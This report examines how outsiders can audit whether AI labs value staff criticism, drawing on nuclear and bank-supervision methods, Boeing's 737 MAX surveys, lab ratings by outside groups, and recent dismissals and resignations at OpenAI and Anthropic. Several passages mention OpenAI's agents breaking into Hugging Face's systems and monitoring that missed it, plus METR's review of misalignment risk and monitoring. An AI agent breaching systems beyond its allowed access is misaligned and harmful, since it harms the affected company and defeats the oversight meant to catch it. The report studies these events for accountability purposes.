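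In a focus group, several employees discuss a subject together. Senior or dominant people can distort the discussion, although the IAEA points out that auditors can also learn about the organisation from this. At a lab, auditors could ask two groups of evaluators the same question, one with their manager present and one without. If only the second group mentions unanswered objections, that suggests the manager's presence discourages criticism.

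Observers at a release meeting can see how an executive reacts to objections, and could sort the reactions into the six categories that Pandolfo and colleagues use for responses to warnings. But people behave differently when watched, and the IAEA warns against generalising from a few observations. Minutes of meetings held before the audit was announced provide a partial check.

An independent team should deliver its report to the board, a regulator or another body that can act on it. Managers should be able to correct factual errors but not edit the conclusions. The IAEA recommends a follow-up 6 to 18 months later to see whether the organisation has done what it planned.

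### When surveys and interviews disagree

Suppose 80% of a lab's staff say in a survey that they can criticise decisions without fear, but 12 of 30 evaluators say in interviews that they are afraid to. Averaging the two results would produce a figure that is accurate for neither the staff as a whole nor the evaluators.

The IAEA tells assessors to analyse each source separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. Each assessor looks for themes independently before the team agrees on a common set. If the sources conflict, the team goes back to the original material and, if necessary, holds a few more interviews or focus groups on that subject. The team compares the organisation with the agency's description of a strong safety culture only after these steps. This order makes assessors less likely to see only what they expected.

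The Canada Energy Regulator asks assessors to look for differences between sources as well as common themes. It treats a gap between what a company says it intends and what people do as evidence about the culture. It also suggests that a survey can come first and identify topics for the interviews. This saves time, but interviewers who have seen the survey results may concentrate on the problems it found and miss the ones that staff concealed in their answers. Auditors could avoid this by holding one round of interviews before they see the results and another afterwards.

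Neither method has a rule for deciding which source to believe. In the example, the auditors should first look up the evaluators' survey answers. If 40% of them also reported fear, the sources agree, and the evaluators were just too small a group to change the company-wide average much. If only 20% did, the auditors could ask some evaluators how they understood the question and whether they trusted the survey's promise of anonymity.

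### Boeing's 2016 survey

A staff survey at Boeing found signs of trouble more than six years before outside experts began to examine the company's culture. American law lets the FAA delegate some certification work to a manufacturer's employees. More than 1,000 people at Boeing inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests on the FAA's behalf. Like safety evaluators at an AI lab, they judge the products of the company that pays them, though the FAA also gives them legal authority.

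The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX describes a survey of these employees that Boeing ran in November 2016. More than 520 people took part, and 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure. Four in five of these, or about 31% of all respondents, had experienced it in more than one situation. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their double role. The survey also showed that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure.

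At a hearing in October 2019, a member of Congress asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the survey's 39% figure. Muilenburg instead emphasised that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Both figures can be true, because people can know how to report a problem and still be afraid to do it. If Boeing had published only the 97% figure, its reporting system would have looked excellent.

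In response to the results, Boeing prepared a presentation on lessons and next steps. Its chief engineer, John Hamilton, testified that the company regularly trained managers in how to treat certification staff. He said the FAA had audited Boeing's response and agreed with it. The committee still thought the 39% should have been a warning to both the company and the regulator. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020), after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

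The survey doesn't show that pressure on certification staff caused the crashes. It covered people working on a range of airliners, according to BloombergQuint's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The article also says that an individual gave Congress the results, which Boeing had not included in the documents it handed over. Auditors with no right to see past surveys may never learn that such a result exists.

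### The 2024 expert panel

After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of safety management at companies to which the FAA delegates such work on large airliners. The panel began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. According to Aerospace Testing International, the panel had 24 members, from the FAA, NASA, trade unions, industry, universities and Boeing itself.

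The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. Over 11 weeks, it also held more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour. That total includes FAA employees, which news reports often fail to mention, so the number of Boeing staff interviewed was lower. Its Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a member of the board. The union surveys were valuable because Boeing had no control over them. A lab without a union would need an outside survey, such as AIWI's, instead.

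Boeing had changed a good deal since the crashes, and the panel compared those changes with what staff described.

| What Boeing had put in place | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| A confidential reporting portal, Speak Up | Staff distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their manager |
| Reporting through managers | The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns systematically |
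| A commitment not to retaliate | Managers who decided on pay and promotion could end up investigating reports from their own staff |
| A new reporting structure separating certification staff from the design organisation | Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice, and retaliation through pay and furlough rankings remained possible |
| A campaign called Seek, Speak & Listen | Boeing paid attention to speaking, but little or none to seeking and listening |

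Some certification staff said that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Boeing did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the certification reforms were effective, Boeing supplied none.

A letter to Boeing's board illustrates the difference between employees speaking up and leaders listening. According to the House Transportation Committee, Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to every board member in February and March 2019 about pressure on production staff. He says that none of them replied. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to the crashes. David Calhoun was on the board at the time and later became chief executive. ABC 17 News' *Aviation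 safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* quotes Calhoun's response to the panel's report, in which he urged "all teammates to use their voices to speak up".

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It wanted Boeing to make investigations more independent, to tell people promptly what happened to their reports, and to track concerns that staff raise informally with managers. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in a September 2024 statement, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, and said it was tracking their completion. Completing a recommendation may still change little for staff, as had already happened with the new reporting structure.

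Boeing had some influence over the evidence. The FAA panel had to send every request through two company contacts, Boeing arranged the logistics of the interviews, and some interviewees said its legal department had briefed them beforehand. Such a briefing is more likely to suppress complaints than to create them, so the complaints about retaliation are fairly credible. But the panel usually wrote that "some" or "many" employees held a view, without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how many interviewees feared retaliation, or whether that fear had become more or less common since 2016, when the figure was 29%.

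### Dutch supervision of bank boards

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has examined behaviour and culture at financial companies for more than a decade. VoxEU, an economics website, describes 52 early examinations, including those of 20 banks and 16 insurers. Scholten (2015) explained in a conference talk that supervisors study documents, run a survey, collect self-assessments, interview people and observe a meeting. They then write a report, intervene and track how the company responds.

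To find the causes of visible behaviour, the supervisors first examine how a group makes decisions, leads and communicates, then the relationships within the group and the beliefs behind them. This can reveal problems that a count of complaints would miss. In an example from VoxEU, top managers kept their opinions to themselves at board meetings because they felt insecure.

DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) summarises its examinations of 19 banks since 2015. At about half, boards did not sufficiently involve internal control functions, which check risk and compliance. Some banks consulted them too late and scheduled too little time for critical discussion. Evaluators at an AI lab would be in the same position if they received a release plan the day before launch. At one bank where risk management was supposedly a priority, senior managers paid close attention to commercial successes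 but not to deals that staff had blocked because of the risk, so employees concluded that commercial success mattered more.

About half of the 19 banks had an optimistic view of their own risk culture, and limited critical dialogue was even more common among them. This is a good reason not to rely on executives' own assessments. But DNB mostly chose banks where it already had concerns, so its proportions don't describe banks in general. DNB also reports that many banks have improved since 2015, but this is partly a judgment of its own success as a supervisor.

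The method covers executives better than ordinary staff. The FRC's *De Nederlandsche Bank* notes that the supervisors concentrate on boards and senior management and spend less time on how culture develops from the bottom up. At a lab, auditors would need to observe the executives who decide on releases and also interview the people whose objections never reached those executives.

### Outside reviews of AI labs

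Anthropic promises to have a third party review, roughly once a year, whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether Anthropic documented every report of a possible breach, whether the board received its quarterly updates, and whether staff comments on a risk report reached the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could pass even if its executives had read all the comments and dismissed them without a reason. Reviewers also don't have to ask staff what they chose not to report.

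The policy's rules for outside reviewers of risk reports are a better model for a culture audit. These reviewers must have incentives to be candid, so their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in its hierarchy must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The policy doesn't repeat these rules for the annual compliance review. It requires an outside review of a risk report only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information, or when the trust asks for one.

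METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had such access when it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Although METR was judging risk, auditors of culture would need unpublished material just as much, because few labs will publish an objection and the executive's reply to it.

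Auditors could start a culture audit by picking ten decisions from the past year, including releases, safety tests and strategic choices. For each, they could read the drafts and objections, then interview the critic, the executive and a colleague who had doubts but said nothing. They could check whether the criticism arrived in time, whether the reply addressed its reasons and what changed. Personnel records would show what happened to the critic afterwards.

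AI labs would need these audits more often than older industries do. The Canada Energy Regulator recommends a full assessment every three to five years, and the IAEA typically recommends one every two to three, but a lab can release several models and replace much of its leadership in that time. A small audit of ten decisions every year would be more useful than a review on the scale of Boeing's every four years.

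### Independence and accuracy

A lab that hires its own auditor can replace one that is too critical. Boeing could not choose its panel because Congress had ordered the review and the FAA selected the experts. A lab could get closer to that arrangement by letting independent directors, or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, hire the auditor on a multi-year contract.

Personal ties are harder to exclude. Anthropic bars its employees' relatives, partners and housemates from serving as reviewers, but not their friends or people who hope to work there. The field has few employers, so many qualified auditors will be friends with employees or hope to join the company. Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest. One member of the FAA panel managed the FAA's office for Boeing, although the panel also assessed how well the FAA oversaw Boeing. The auditor should at least publish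 such connections.

The Canadian regulator suggests combining insiders, who understand the technology and the company's history, with outsiders, who are more neutral and may get franker answers where trust is low. At a lab, insiders could help auditors understand the documents, but they should stay out of the interviews, because few people will describe retaliation in front of a colleague.

Managers can also shape an audit by choosing the interviewees. Auditors can measure this effect by drawing 30 names at random from the staff list and asking the lab to nominate 30 other people. If 12 of the random group and 4 of the nominees describe objections that nobody answered, the gap is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21, and the lab has probably nominated unusually contented people. Auditors should base their estimates on the random group, but also let anyone volunteer, since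 a random draw may miss the person with the most to report.

Auditors can make rehearsed answers less of a problem by asking about specific events. An employee can easily learn to say that the company welcomes debate, but five employees would find it much harder to prepare matching accounts of who objected to a test in March, what the reply was and what changed, especially if the auditors have the emails. Auditors should also ask every interviewee what the lab told them about the audit, and publish the answers.

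Even with honest interviewees, two auditors may interpret the same notes differently. Suppose each reads notes from the same 40 interviews and decides whether each person fears retaliation. Both say yes in 6 cases, both say no in 26, and they disagree in 8. They agree on 80% of the interviews, but because each said yes to a quarter of them, they would have agreed on about 62.5% by chance. The chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. That is well below what Pandolfo and colleagues achieved when coding replies, and too low to support a precise comparison between labs.

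Auditors can compare labs by counting, in the same way at each one, the objections that got a written answer before a release. A recruit or a regulator would learn more from those counts than from a vague word such as "some". The IAEA would object to the comparison, because it says that assessments of this kind can't produce a performance index and that each organisation's culture is unique. Its objection is persuasive for broad themes such as trust, but less so for these counts.

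Secrecy about research makes audits harder, but the problem is manageable. Members of the Boeing panel signed non-disclosure agreements that kept proprietary information out of their report and prevented them from using assistants to gather material. A lab could clear a few assistants in advance and let auditors see technical details on its premises. Auditors usually need to know whether a reply addressed an objection, and they can often report that without describing the model or the test.

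Auditors also have to protect the people who talk to them. If an evaluator says that she lost a promotion for criticising a release, and the auditors then ask for her personnel file alone, the lab will know who complained. The auditors should instead request the files of everyone at her level, even though they need only a few.

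## Ratings of AI labs by outside organisations

Auditors need a lab's permission to read its records and question its staff, but organisations that rate labs work mainly from public documents, so they can score a lab that refuses to cooperate and compare it with its competitors. The most extensive such rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the grades rest largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, and only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

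The four indicators in the Governance and Accountability domain cover a company's legal structure, how much of its whistleblowing policy is public, how good that policy is, and whether staff can safely raise concerns in practice.

### The indicator for reporting culture

The institute wants its culture indicator to show whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear and with confidence that someone will address them. That is close to the four conditions for valuing criticism. It draws on six kinds of evidence:

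- documented whistleblowing cases;
- non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, and whether the company enforces them;
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent;
- third-party evidence of psychological safety;
- leaks of safety information;
- departures linked to how the company governs safety.

Evidence from the last 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, to reward companies that reform. Counted back from 3 June 2026, this period includes Anthropic's July 2024 promise to stop using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. It excludes the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, which The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* dates to May 2024. Any cut-off will produce cases like this, but this one halves the weight of one of the industry's most relevant events because of a difference of a few weeks.

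The institute also says that, as best practice, a company should have a clear recent record of protecting staff who report safety concerns and acting on those concerns, with no credible retaliation cases in the last 24 months. Its leaders should praise internal critics. The company should promise not to enforce old non-disclosure agreements on safety topics, and it should have few leaks. At least 70% of staff should agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear" in at least one anonymised survey.

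No company meets this standard on the evidence in the Index. The institute lists incidents, press reports, contract terms and public statements, but no staff survey for any of the nine companies. The Future of Life Institute had none in its December 2025 evidence either. It may not have searched thoroughly. None of the 16 whistleblowing questions it sent to companies asks for survey results, so a lab with a good result would have had to volunteer it.

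The 70% threshold would also be easier to meet than it looks. The institute doesn't set a minimum response rate or say who should run the survey. If "70% of staff" means 70% of those who reply, a lab where 40% reply could pass if only 28% of its employees agreed. Because one survey is enough, a lab that got 64%, 67%, 71% and 66% in four successive quarters could submit only the 71%. A lab could also pass when most of its safety evaluators don't feel safe, as long as enough other staff do. A minimum response rate, an outside surveyor and a separate result for safety staff would fix most of these problems.

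The incidents in the evidence are hard to compare. Two of the three recent cases listed for Google began with complaints about managers' personal conduct in its sales and cloud businesses, and a judge dismissed one of those claims. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so it would have more disputes even if it treated critics equally well. The institute found no reported incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation.

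A low incident count may only mean that few incidents become known, as with the drug errors in Edmondson's hospital units. Few leaks could likewise mean either that a lab resolves concerns internally or that its staff are afraid.

### Scores for whistleblowing policies

The institute uses a more mechanical method to rate the quality of whistleblowing policies. It scores 29 items from 0 to 10, most of them based on an international standard (ISO 37002), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The items fall into five groups: eight on reporting channels, seven on protection from retaliation, five on investigations, five on quality control and four on AI safety. The institute averages the items in each group and then averages the five groups, so an AI safety item counts for a twentieth of the total and a reporting channel item for a fortieth.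 The institute gives an item 0 if it finds no information on it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) contains the scores for July 2025, and a later table with the same title contains those for December 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
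| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2026 Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5 out of 10, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0. Even a lab that perfectly followed the international standard, ISO 37002, would not score 10. In July 2025 the institute scored the standard itself on the same items, except those on AI safety, and gave it 8.35.

The order of the top three means very little. A plain average of the 29 items would put Google first with 5.90, ahead of Anthropic with 5.86 and OpenAI with 5.83. Google's total also seems to contain a mistake. Google got 10 on all four AI safety items, but the published average for that group is 9. With an average of 10, Google would score 5.8 overall and lead the table under the institute's own method.

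A lab's scores can also change when its policies don't. In the 2026 survey, Google reported no changes to its whistleblowing arrangements since the previous year, yet its total rose from 4.9 to 5.6 between December and July, and its ratings changed on 11 of the 29 items. Its rating for anonymous two-way reporting fell from 10 to 0, while its rating for protecting the people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. The raters may have read the same material more carefully the second time, but that would mean the first scores were wrong. Similarly, Anthropic got 7 for measuring its system's effectiveness and 8 for independent certification in July 2025, then 0 for both in the next two editions. Because scores vary this much between editions, a difference of less than a point between two labs is not worth much attention.

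Counting missing information as zero gives companies a reason to disclose more, and staff can hardly rely on a protection they have never seen. But it also makes a secretive company look the same as one with no protections. Meta's total more than doubled in July 2026, when the raters could use its survey answers, which they could not do for the previous edition. Some of that increase probably reflects more disclosure rather than better treatment of staff.

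The institute cannot verify such answers and assumes they are true. Meta scored 10 for protecting staff who report breaches of its safety framework, although it said it was still developing its reporting protocol. The Future of Life Institute also relied on survey answers in December 2025, when five companies took part (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

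All nine companies got 0 for measuring how well their systems work, which would include tracking outcomes, delays, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who made reports. They also got 0 for monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. Without such monitoring, subtle retaliation may go unnoticed.

OpenAI's ratings for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months both rose from 0 to 10 after it revised its policy in January 2026. Anthropic has 0 for both. No item covers whether a reply addresses the critic's reasons or whether criticism can change a decision.

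### How reviewers turn the evidence into a grade

Seven outside experts grade the companies. Each reads the evidence for the domains that match their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain, from A+ (worth 4.3) to F (worth 0). The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each company's domain grades, then averages the six domain grades to get its overall grade. The culture indicator does not get a separate score.

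The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain because it wants reviewers to emphasise what they consider most critical. That makes some sense, since no formula would combine evidence as varied as a court case and a leader's speech well. But reviewers who agree on the facts can then give different grades. Suppose two reviewers both think a lab deserves 1.0 for culture and 3.3 for the rest of its governance. If one gives culture 25% of the weight and the other gives it 60%, their grades will be about 2.7 (a B−) and 1.9 (roughly a C). The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't find out how much weight culture received.

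Anthropic got a B for governance, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The first three have almost equal policy scores, so other evidence must explain most of the gap between their grades. Reviewers said that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies, and that Meta was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement", among other things. Corporate structure also counts towards the grade, so Anthropic's B is not a grade for how it treats critics.

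Culture has even less influence on the overall grade. If all four governance indicators had equal weight, culture would count for one twenty-fourth of the total. A lab that improved from F to A on culture alone would gain 0.17 points, less than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute says that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The evidence behind the overall grade is therefore a better guide to a lab's culture than the grade itself.

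### Scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, gave xAI 75% for speak-up culture in its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, gave xAI's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10 and its governance an F.

Both can be right because they rate different things. SaferAI's researchers used 65 weighted criteria to score what 12 companies commit to in their safety frameworks. The institute looked for the details of a working whistleblowing system, such as who receives a report and how quickly they must respond. xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, though it has stated that employees have protections when they warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That statement can earn credit as a commitment in SaferAI's rating and still leave most of the institute's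 29 items blank.

SaferAI also credited xAI for staff surveys that ask about AI progress, not about whether employees can criticise the company. The surveys may help xAI anticipate new risks, but a reader who saw them listed as evidence of a good culture could easily assume they measure how safe staff feel to speak up.

The study's scores are easier to check than the Index's because SaferAI published the supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores. The researchers acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Although xAI got a high mark for speak-up culture, the industry's frameworks scored low overall. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

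### AIWI's transparency rating

AIWI, which also runs the survey of lab staff, rates only how much a company publishes about its whistleblowing system. AIWI's *AI Companies* defines three levels:

- Level 0: the company says that it has a policy and gives basic contact details;
- Level 1: anyone can read the full policy, including how investigations work and whom it protects;
- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who have since left, and staff trust as measured by anonymous surveys.

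AIWI follows six labs, and OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). In July 2026 these were the only companies in the Index with a public whistleblowing policy, and AIWI has put no lab at Level 2.

A lab could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show widespread retaliation. AIWI acknowledges this, and it is a strength of the rating because a lab gets credit for disclosing bad news. A lab at Level 2 would also give outsiders the survey results and case counts that the Future of Life Institute lacks. Such disclosure is feasible, since AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

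AIWI also mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three, whereas the institute's table puts Google near the top. The criteria may differ, but the simplest explanation is that Google ranks well in the table because the other AI labs have weak systems.

Anthropic says it will verify compliance with its whistleblowing policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this as the first such commitment by a leading AI company, while the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 for effectiveness metrics. The zero seems fair until Anthropic publishes results, because it has promised to measure something without saying what.

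Agreement between these raters is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they share sources and a belief in the value of published policies, and so are likely to miss the same things. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in another domain of its Index, and AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, the institute, SaferAI and Stuart Russell, who sits on the Index's review panel, all signed on to AIWI's campaign for labs to publish their policies.

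### Employee-review sites

Sites such as Glassdoor publish anonymous reviews by current and former employees. These reviewers have worked at the company, but they are self-selected, and their star ratings mix pay, workload and management with how the company treats criticism. When a lab has few reviews, a handful of new ones can change its average considerably. If a lab has 20 reviews averaging 4.2 stars and five dismissed employees each give it one star, the average falls to about 3.6. A lab can raise its average just as easily by encouraging contented staff to post, while a non-disparagement clause may keep former staff from writing anything. The text of the reviews is more useful than the stars, because if several people independently describe unanswered objections to releases, an auditor or a journalist has something specific to investigate.

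### Paperwork and practice

One objection to most of these ratings is that they reward written policies. A lab's lawyers could add the missing clauses in a few weeks without any executive becoming more willing to listen to criticism. Meta's policy score rose while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. AIWI itself describes policies as "statements – not action". One lab insider told AIWI that they expected subtle, indirect consequences for using official channels, rather than dismissal, and no policy score would measure those consequences.

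Published policies do, however, let employees read the procedures without revealing that they are thinking of making a report. Another insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the company's procedures, and a former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken part in whistleblowing training. A policy can also provide protection that the law doesn't. AIWI points out that a breach of a lab's own safety framework may not be illegal, so someone who reports it may be protected only if the lab's policy covers such reports and gives staff rights they can enforce in court.

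Comparing labs may also pressure them to improve. The Information reports that OpenAI's revised policy followed similar steps by Anthropic and could push other companies to do the same. New laws were also pressing labs to improve, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. One company, which The Information doesn't name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

These benefits are a good reason for labs to publish their policies, but a high score still isn't good evidence that a lab values criticism. A specific promise is more useful, because people can check whether the lab keeps it. If OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports within seven days and an employee waits a month, she can show that the company broke its own rule. Recruits could pick the promises that matter most to them, such as deadlines for replies and protection from retaliation, and ask current and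 former staff whether the lab keeps them.

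## Resignations, dismissals and leaks as evidence

A disputed dismissal or a bitter resignation letter can reveal how a lab treated a particular critic, which its published policies can't. That is why the Future of Life Institute counts such cases in its Index. But outsiders hear about only some disputes, often from one side. Staff behaviour is also ambiguous, because people who criticise their employer in public may feel safe or may have given up on internal channels, and those who stay silent may be content or afraid.

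### The 2024 exit agreements at OpenAI

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity. According to a forum post cited in AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, these terms had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had been publicly confirmed as released. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. While such terms applied, outsiders could not treat former employees' silence as a sign that they had left satisfied.

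Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, criticised the company's safety culture when he resigned in May 2024 (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

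In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former lab employees published the "right to warn" letter, which asked AI companies to give up such agreements and support a culture of open criticism. Of the seven signatories whom AIWI names, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was a current employee. People still at the labs may have had less to complain about, or they may have risked more by signing.

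OpenAI reversed its position on the equity after press coverage, made its full whistleblowing policy public that October and revised it in January 2026. The reversal is good evidence that publicity can change a lab's contracts, but much weaker evidence that executives had become more willing to listen to staff.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three members of its safety teams. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

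Fired OpenAI employees say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini report what each employee says about OpenAI's stated reasons.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI put nothing in writing |
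| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal |

OpenAI told NPR that all three fired safety researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company cited a breach of trust but gave no specifics.

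According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had investigated the breach alongside METR. People use disappearing messages to leak secrets, but also to keep their employer from reading their conversations. The setting also deletes the messages that could have shown why the researchers used it.

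Whether a dismissal was lawful doesn't settle whether the lab values criticism. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a matter within the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. So a dismissal can be lawful and still frighten colleagues into silence. A lab that welcomes criticism could also have good reason to fire someone who passed on security details. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July, made a similar point, according to 爱范儿's Chinese article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thinks the type of information is crucial to judging whether OpenAI was right.

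On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to tell them by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Their letter also describes an episode that may be more revealing than the dismissals. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

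If this account is accurate, staff voiced a criticism and people with authority heard it, but their reply addressed the schedule rather than the monitoring. The warning also seems to have been well founded. Constantin reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. But monitors available at the time might not have caught it. Outsiders also don't know how many other warnings the same executives acted on.

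### Resignations and warnings from current staff

Jacob Coxon, who had researched model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Unusually, two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed parts of his warning, as Nolan describes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

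This is some evidence that senior researchers at Anthropic feel able to express very bleak views in public. It would be stronger if their views had been less welcome to their employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the industry to slow down. Both researchers have skills that any lab would want, and they wrote mainly about the dangers of the technology and the race to build it. A case in which a junior engineer publicly attacked a particular release, and got a fair performance review afterwards, would be better evidence of how Anthropic treats critics.

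Coxon's complaint was mainly about Anthropic's strategy, not about whether the lab listened to criticism. He thought his colleagues there knew how dangerous the technology could be, but were "locked in a race" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Someone who thinks a lab's strategy is wrong may leave even if the lab answers his criticism promptly and thoroughly.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). This gave him an unusually good view of how the company handled evidence about risk. In an October essay for *The Atlantic*, he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he argued that the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one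 launch to the next", and that it should learn from nuclear power plants (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He later told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

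Robinson's charge is more about safety culture than the treatment of critics. The two are connected because haste often leaves too little time to answer objections, but a company could answer every objection and still move too fast. A resignation counts as evidence on the four conditions only if it shows what objections the person raised inside the company and what came of them.

Departing staff differ in how much they reveal. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations in the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to let values govern actions, but didn't specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI cited the company's emerging advertising strategy. Because she named a specific issue, a reader can at least ask who else objected to it and how executives responded.

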